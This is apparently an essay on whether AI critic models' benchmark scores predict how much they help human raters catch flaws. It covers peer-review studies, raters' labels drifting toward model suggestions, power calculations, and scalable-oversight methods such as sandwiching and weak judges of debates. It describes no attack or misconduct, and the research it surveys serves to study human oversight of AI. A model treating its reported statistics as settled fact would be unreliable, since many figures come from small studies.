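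The scientists' comments show why a critic needs more than skill at finding checkable errors. Their most common complaint was that the AI didn't know what a field treats as normal. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. That was true, but the expert explained that CERN keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to publish it. A rater from outside the field wouldn't know to dismiss the comment and might well lower the paper's rating.

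In 37 comments, scientists complained that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air quality in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper corrected it in eight lines and an equation. These false alarms take more work to check than a reported bug, because a rater can check a bug by looking at the line but may have to read the whole paper to confirm that something is missing.

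Kim and colleagues turned their data into an automated benchmark, PeerReview Bench, in which a model judges each criticism. Precision is the share of an AI's criticisms that are correct, significant and well evidenced. Recall is the share of such criticisms by human reviewers that the AI also raised. Claude Opus 4.5 (50.9%) scored higher than GPT-5.2 (47.4%) on F1, which combines precision and recall, but the scientists preferred GPT-5.2's criticisms. Precision ranks all three models in the same order as the scientists did, which is expected because it measures nearly the same thing.

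Newer models didn't do better on this benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 41.4%, below GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22.6%, about half of Gemini 3.0 Pro's score. But when Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 fifteen criticisms instead of five, its F1 rose to 58.6%, moving it from well below the best model to well above it.

Two benchmarks of the same kind of work can also rank models differently. Gemini 3 Flash caught 36 of Litvak's planted errors, the fewest of any general-purpose model in that test, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each caught at least 56. On PeerReview Bench, Gemini 3 Flash had slightly higher recall than either of them.

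### Room for a critic to add something

Human reviewers of the same paper mostly made different points. 26% of one reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review, and a single AI reviewer covered about the same share, 27%. This favours ranking critics by recall, as is true whenever a single rater finds few of the flaws.

Recall on PeerReview Bench, however, counts only points that some human reviewer raised. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched no human one, and 82% of those were correct. They tended to be less important than the matched ones, but some would be new to every reviewer.

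Two criticisms of the same paper made the same point 21% of the time when they came from different AI reviewers, compared with 3% when they came from different people. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) similarly found that, for research on microbes and cancer, language models tended to name the same limitations in a paper, while experts named different, complementary ones.

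*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* argues that reviewers who all read the same AI assessment may copy its mistakes and share its blind spots, and that a journal might learn more by giving it to only one of them. A critic whose output goes to every reviewer could therefore raise each one's recall while reducing what the panel finds as a whole.

### When reviewers had the AI's review in view

At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, human reviewers could read an AI review of each of the 22,977 papers in full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful. Respondents rated them better than human reviews at identifying technical errors but more likely to dwell on minor issues. These ratings are roughly what one would expect from a critic that is better at finding errors than at judging how much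 they matter.

Yet only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their evaluation, while 55.6% said that it hadn't. 46.6% thought it had raised concerns that a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% thought it had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught. Answering was voluntary, and nobody checked whether the changed evaluations were better. But a critic's reviews can evidently be popular without changing most judgements.

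Two other experiments measured the quality of people's reviews. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a randomised trial on 22,467 reviews at another AI conference, ICLR 2025. Reviewers who received a model's feedback revised their reviews 26.6% of the time. The feedback usually improved the reviews, but acceptance rates didn't change.

The other experiment is unusual in testing several critics. According to its abstract for the Peer Review Congress, people reviewed manuscripts alone or with one of three AI systems: Symby (a tool built for scientific evaluation), GPT-4 or Claude Sonnet 3. The systems also wrote reviews on their own. Reviews by people with AI help received the highest quality scores, and those written with Symby scored 4.2. The systems' own scores can be compared with their users' scores, which is close to the comparison this question calls for. But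 a review with a high score may still miss the main flaw, because graders may reward clarity and thoroughness.

### Ratings that drift towards the model

Where there is no answer key, researchers usually take the agreement of several people as the standard. An assistant can influence that agreement.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI judge that rates teaching videos for a particular kind of learner, such as whether the pace suits a beginner. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's ratings and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's ratings with wrong ones. Participants caught 44% of these errors, meaning they marked their agreement as 2 or less out of 5, and also rejected 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors two points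 off and 55% of those four points off.

The experts rarely acted on what they noticed. They changed their own rating in 21% of cases where the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was correct. Rating the videos first may have protected them. The fact-checkers who over-relied on an assistant's reasoning had seen its output from the start. But raters who seldom change their minds also gain little from a critic that is right. In one video, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All twelve experts had accepted the explanation, but the AI flagged the error.

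The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale after they saw the AI's output. No group rated the videos a second time without the AI, so practice could explain some of the change. The researcher who set the correct ratings had read the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues measured error against the experts' own unassisted ratings instead, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10.

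Dong and colleagues take the experts' increased agreement with one another as independent evidence that the AI helped, but Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) give a reason for doubt in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They had 410 online workers label quotations from community conversations about topics such as why people did or didn't get a COVID vaccine. Most quotations went to five workers, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without help, the workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. Workers who saw its suggestions chose 81–87% of them, depending on how they were displayed.

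The workers also agreed more with each other when the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance. All five chose 38% of those labels, up from 8% without suggestions. They felt more confident but weren't faster. The number of quotations labeled as basing decisions on data rose from 4 to 19, enough to change what a researcher would conclude about the community.

Nobody can say whether the new labels were worse, because these quotations have no correct labels apart from people's judgements. But GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Uplift would be inflated in the same way if the reference answers came from people who had used one of the critics under test, since that critic's raters would match them more closely. The models were older and the workers were not specialists, so Schroeder and colleagues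 leave open whether experts would be less influenced by the suggestions.

### The case from correlated scores

However, a critic that is strong on code is probably strong elsewhere too, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores, far more than any other factor.

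This is a reasonable way to guess which of two critics is better when their overall abilities differ greatly. It also fits the results for chatbots, where GPT-4o helped people more than a much smaller model did.

Epoch gives two possible explanations for the pattern. A single underlying ability may determine how well a model does on every task, in which case a better coder should also be a better reviewer of policy summaries. Or developers may work on many separate abilities because customers want them all, in which case an ability that nobody trains or tests could lag. Epoch found slight evidence for the second explanation in a smaller factor, associated with strength in computer tasks and weakness in advanced mathematics, on which Claude models score high. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirms this difference, though the gap in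 mathematics may be closing in recent models.

The correlations also overstate how well a score separates the critics a buyer would compare. Epoch notes that many of the rankings include models released years apart, and an old model will trail a new one on almost any test. Rankings of models released within a few months of each other may agree less. Some of the correlations use as few as five models.

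Epoch's categories, which are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", also don't cover open-ended work. The benchmarks that weigh most in its general factor have answers or results that a program can check. Most of them test whether a model can solve a problem, not whether it can explain to someone else what is wrong with a solution. The 0.68 therefore shows only that models that rank high on one kind of checkable work tend to rank high on others.

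Suppose that they carry over to open-ended critique equally well. The correlation between scores and uplift on open-ended work is still unknown, and a chain of two good correlations can be weak. If r₁ is the correlation between critics' code scores and their open-ended scores, and r₂ is the correlation between their open-ended scores and their uplift there, the correlation between code scores and uplift can be as low as

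r₁ × r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If code scores correlate with open-ended scores at r₁ = 0.68, and open-ended scores correlate with uplift at r₂ = 0.7, the correlation between code scores and uplift could be as low as −0.05, so the code ranking could be useless for predicting uplift. If code scores predict uplift only through open-ended scores, the correlation is the product of the two, about 0.48. With r₁ at 0.68, r₂ would have to exceed about 0.73 to guarantee a positive correlation (the match with Epoch's median is a coincidence).

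## What a direct test would take

Researchers could test the link between benchmark scores and uplift directly by giving different critics to comparable groups of raters and counting the flaws each group catches. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work with the OpenAI team behind the summary critic, wrote in 2022 that in some sense the clearest evaluation would measure how much critiques improve the speed and accuracy of people's judgements. He added that the effects were small and that getting a clear signal would take a huge amount of human time.

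Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI first tried a similar test, in which raters compared answers and the consensus of five unassisted people counted as correct. Critiques written by people made individual raters significantly more accurate, while the gains from the model's critiques were small and not statistically significant. This fits the helpfulness ratings, which also favoured human critiques, though the two gains may not differ significantly from each other. The team dropped this task because it needed far more labelling, and had raters list flaws instead.

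Unassisted raters are also getting harder to recruit. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly decided whether programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse, and it considers the resulting estimate of AI's effect unreliable.

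In a study of critics, researchers would choose the items, so raters couldn't withhold any. Raters could still refuse to take part or secretly consult a chatbot, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls contamination of the control group. Losing the unassisted group would be less damaging here than in METR's study, because how the critics rank doesn't depend on that group's results.

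### A design

1. Choose about ten critics with widely spread benchmark scores, and freeze the version of each model. Several should be near the top, because those are the ones buyers choose between. Including weak critics makes a correlation easier to detect, but it can also make the benchmark look better at separating close rivals than it is.
2. Collect code and open-ended work, such as policy summaries, and make about half of the items sound. Some flaws should be planted and others natural. The experts who confirm the natural flaws should not use any of the critics under test, since seeing a model's suggestions can pull people's labels towards it.
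3. Run each critic alone on the same items. If the benchmark turns out to predict uplift badly, this shows where the prediction fails. The critics' recall may differ between the benchmark and the new items, or raters may get little out of the critics with high recall.
4. Assign raters at random to one critic or to none, and show every critic's comments in the same interface. Each rater should keep the same critic throughout, because trust builds up with use. Different raters should judge each item under every condition, so that no critic gets easier items.
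5. Give everyone the same amount of time, including the time spent reading comments. In an early test by Saunders and colleagues, raters listed 1.06 flaws per summary when they saw four critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight, but they took 5.8 and 6.3 minutes. Without a time limit, a critic that writes more may look better partly because its raters work longer.
6. Count both the real flaws that raters catch and the false alarms they report. The people who match raters' reports to known flaws should not know which critic a rater had.

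The critics tested in a study like this may be out of date by the time it finishes, since recall can rise sharply within months. But the study would measure how scores relate to uplift, and that relation may change more slowly than the models do.

### How many judgements each critic needs

A study's power is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two groups that catch a share p₁ and a share p₂ of the flaws, with the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of judgements needed in each group is about

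7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

A judgement here is one rater's attempt to find one flaw.

| Share of flaws caught by the two groups | Judgements per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 390 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 60% and 62% | 9,300 |

The last row is roughly what a test would need to distinguish two good critics if a 5-point benchmark lead improves raters' results by at most 2 points, as the ChatBench results suggest.

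These figures assume the judgements are independent, which they rarely are. If each rater makes 20 judgements, and two judgements by the same rater correlate at 0.05, the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many judgements, which raises the middle row from 1,560 to about 3,000 per group. The trial guidelines also recommend a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the 1,560 to about 2,650 even with independent judgements.

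Most studies with human raters are much smaller. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed papers from a language-processing conference in which people rated the output of models. Most experiments used 100 items or fewer, and three ratings per item was most common. With typical variation between raters and items, a study of that size, with three raters and 100 items, is likely to miss any difference smaller than about a fifth of the rating scale. Small studies that do find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate it. The paper recommends simulating the experiment in advance, with variation in both raters and items, to see how often it would detect the expected effect.

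Comparing a critic's uplift on code with its uplift on open-ended work takes even more data. To detect an uplift that is 5 points higher on code than on summaries, the study needs about 3,120 judgements in each of four groups, four times the total needed to detect a single 5-point uplift.

### How many critics

With six critics, the rank correlation between score and uplift must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the two rankings can differ by at most two swaps of neighbouring critics. With ten critics, a correlation of 0.65 is enough.

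Adding critics is therefore usually better than measuring a few of them very precisely. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.9, that the critics' real uplifts have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the benchmark scores contain no noise. With 390 judgements per critic, each critic's own group contributes an error of about 2.5 points to its measured uplift, and the expected correlation falls to about 0.81. Ten critics would clear their threshold of 0.65 about four times in five, using 3,900 judgements in total. Six critics with 1,560 judgements each would take 9,360 judgements and give an expected correlation of 0.87, but they would clear their threshold of 0.89 less than half the time.

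If the true correlation is only 0.7, an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 14 critics, even with perfectly measured uplifts.

Testing ten critics and an unassisted group, with 390 judgements each, would take 4,290 judgements. At ten minutes each, roughly what the summaries took, that is about 700 hours. At 50 minutes each, the median for CriticGPT's contractors, it is about 3,600 hours. Allowing for judgements that aren't independent, the coding study would cost about $350,000 at METR's rate of $50 an hour, excluding the cost of building the items. That is a lot for a university team but affordable for a company that trains critics.

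### Planted flaws and model raters

The simplest way to save money is to use only planted flaws, since nobody has to search for natural ones. But critics may rank differently on the two kinds, as versions of CriticGPT did. A study that includes both could check whether critics rank the same by uplift on planted flaws as on natural ones. If they do, later studies could use planted flaws alone.

Replacing the human raters with models cuts the cost further. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones on nine tasks, using about five million model calls. An experiment of that size would be too expensive to run with people. Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, but the gain was smaller than in earlier studies. Kenton and colleagues suspect that standard training prepares models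 better for answering questions than for judging debates, and they left the comparison with human judges to future work.

That comparison is worth making because human judges did not separate two debaters that a model judge had rated far apart, and simulated patients did much better with medical chatbots than real people did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing customers of an AI service agent. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 against another. The simulated customers were too cooperative, rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, and gave it higher ratings than people did. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited participants in the United States, India,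 Kenya and Nigeria, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for real ones.

Customer service differs greatly from code review, but a simulated rater with the same habits would accept comments too readily. In the model of assisted rating, both *a* and the share of false alarms accepted would be too high. Such a test would favour critics that make many confident comments, including wrong ones.

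Model raters are probably most reliable on the tasks where researchers need them least. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared models' judgements with people's on 20 datasets. Models were reliable on some tasks, such as judging mathematical reasoning, but on others their agreement with people varied widely and depended on how expert the human judges were.

A mixed design avoids some of these problems. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes collecting model ratings for every item and human ratings for a random sample, then using the sample to correct the model's errors. Because the researchers control which items people rate, the estimate stays valid even if the model predicts human ratings badly, though a poor model saves fewer of them. By Kim's formula, a study that needs 1,560 human judgements per critic would need only about 500 if it also had 15,600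 model judgements that explained 70% of the variation in the human ones, or about 1,130 if they explained 30%. Extra model judgements can't reduce these numbers below about 470 and 1,090.

The lower figure of 30% may be optimistic for assisted rating, because whether a rater notices a particular flaw depends partly on luck and attention, which no model can predict. The researchers would need a pilot with real raters to find out how much the model explains.

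### Sandwiching

Another approach asks whether non-experts with AI help can do as well as experts, rather than ranking critics. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* from sandwiching, a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the model without expert help, and experts check the result only at the end. The participants oversee a model that knows more than they do, as everyone may have to later, but here experts can still find the mistakes.

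Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts. Participants could chat with a model while answering either multiple-choice exam questions or questions about a roughly 5,000-word story, which they had five minutes to consult.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
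| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or people without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The gains are large, but the experiment was small. Each task had five participants and 100 questions per condition, and the researchers removed the best participant from each group because they had beaten the model without help. This kept the model's performance between the participants' and the experts', as the method requires, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model, but raters who oversee real work seldom get that feedback.

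A later study, *Confirmation bias* (2025), tested ways of helping people judge a model's answers and found no overall advantage over simply letting them consult the model. This was partly because the help was poor, since experts considered many of the AI-written research guidelines given to participants unhelpful.

Sandwiching suits open-ended work because experts can judge a result that has no answer key. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts work with a model on a product requirements document, which describes what the software should do. An expert who did not help write it then evaluates how well it reflects what the user wanted. To test a ranking of critics this way, researchers would give each group of non-experts a different critic and have the same experts check all the results. The method stops working on tasks where models have overtaken the experts,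 because nobody can then check the results.

### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, want benchmarks themselves to include people. In what they call a centaur evaluation, a person and an AI solve a task together, and the score belongs to the pair. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a page about the project, writes the score for model i as

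Y = fᵢ(K, L),

where K is the model's budget of tokens and L is the person's time in minutes. For a critic, fᵢ(K, 0) is the critic alone, fᵢ(0, L) the unassisted rater, and fᵢ(K, L) the assisted rater, so the design above is a centaur evaluation of critics. The formula also suggests varying L, since a critic that helps raters with five minutes may add little for raters with an hour.

According to the page, such evaluations are rare because they are expensive, their results are hard to reproduce, and machine learning teams lack experience with experiments on people. Its own evaluations were still in preparation.

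A pair can also score well without the rater overseeing the critic. If the rater simply copies a strong critic's verdicts, the pair scores as well as the critic alone. Researchers would therefore have to report results separately for items the critic gets wrong, as Jain and colleagues did. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes scoring pairs on something close to complementarity, which is a stricter test than uplift.

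*CentaurEval* (2025) shows that a benchmark of this kind is feasible for coding. Participants in three professional tracks passed 17–20% of the tasks alone, the AI alone passed 0–1%, and the two together passed 30–33%, taking about as long as people alone or slightly less. But the tasks are designed so that the AI scores near zero alone, which leaves almost no variation in solo scores to compare with uplift. To test whether a critic's score predicts how much it helps, researchers need tasks on which some critics do well alone and others do badly.
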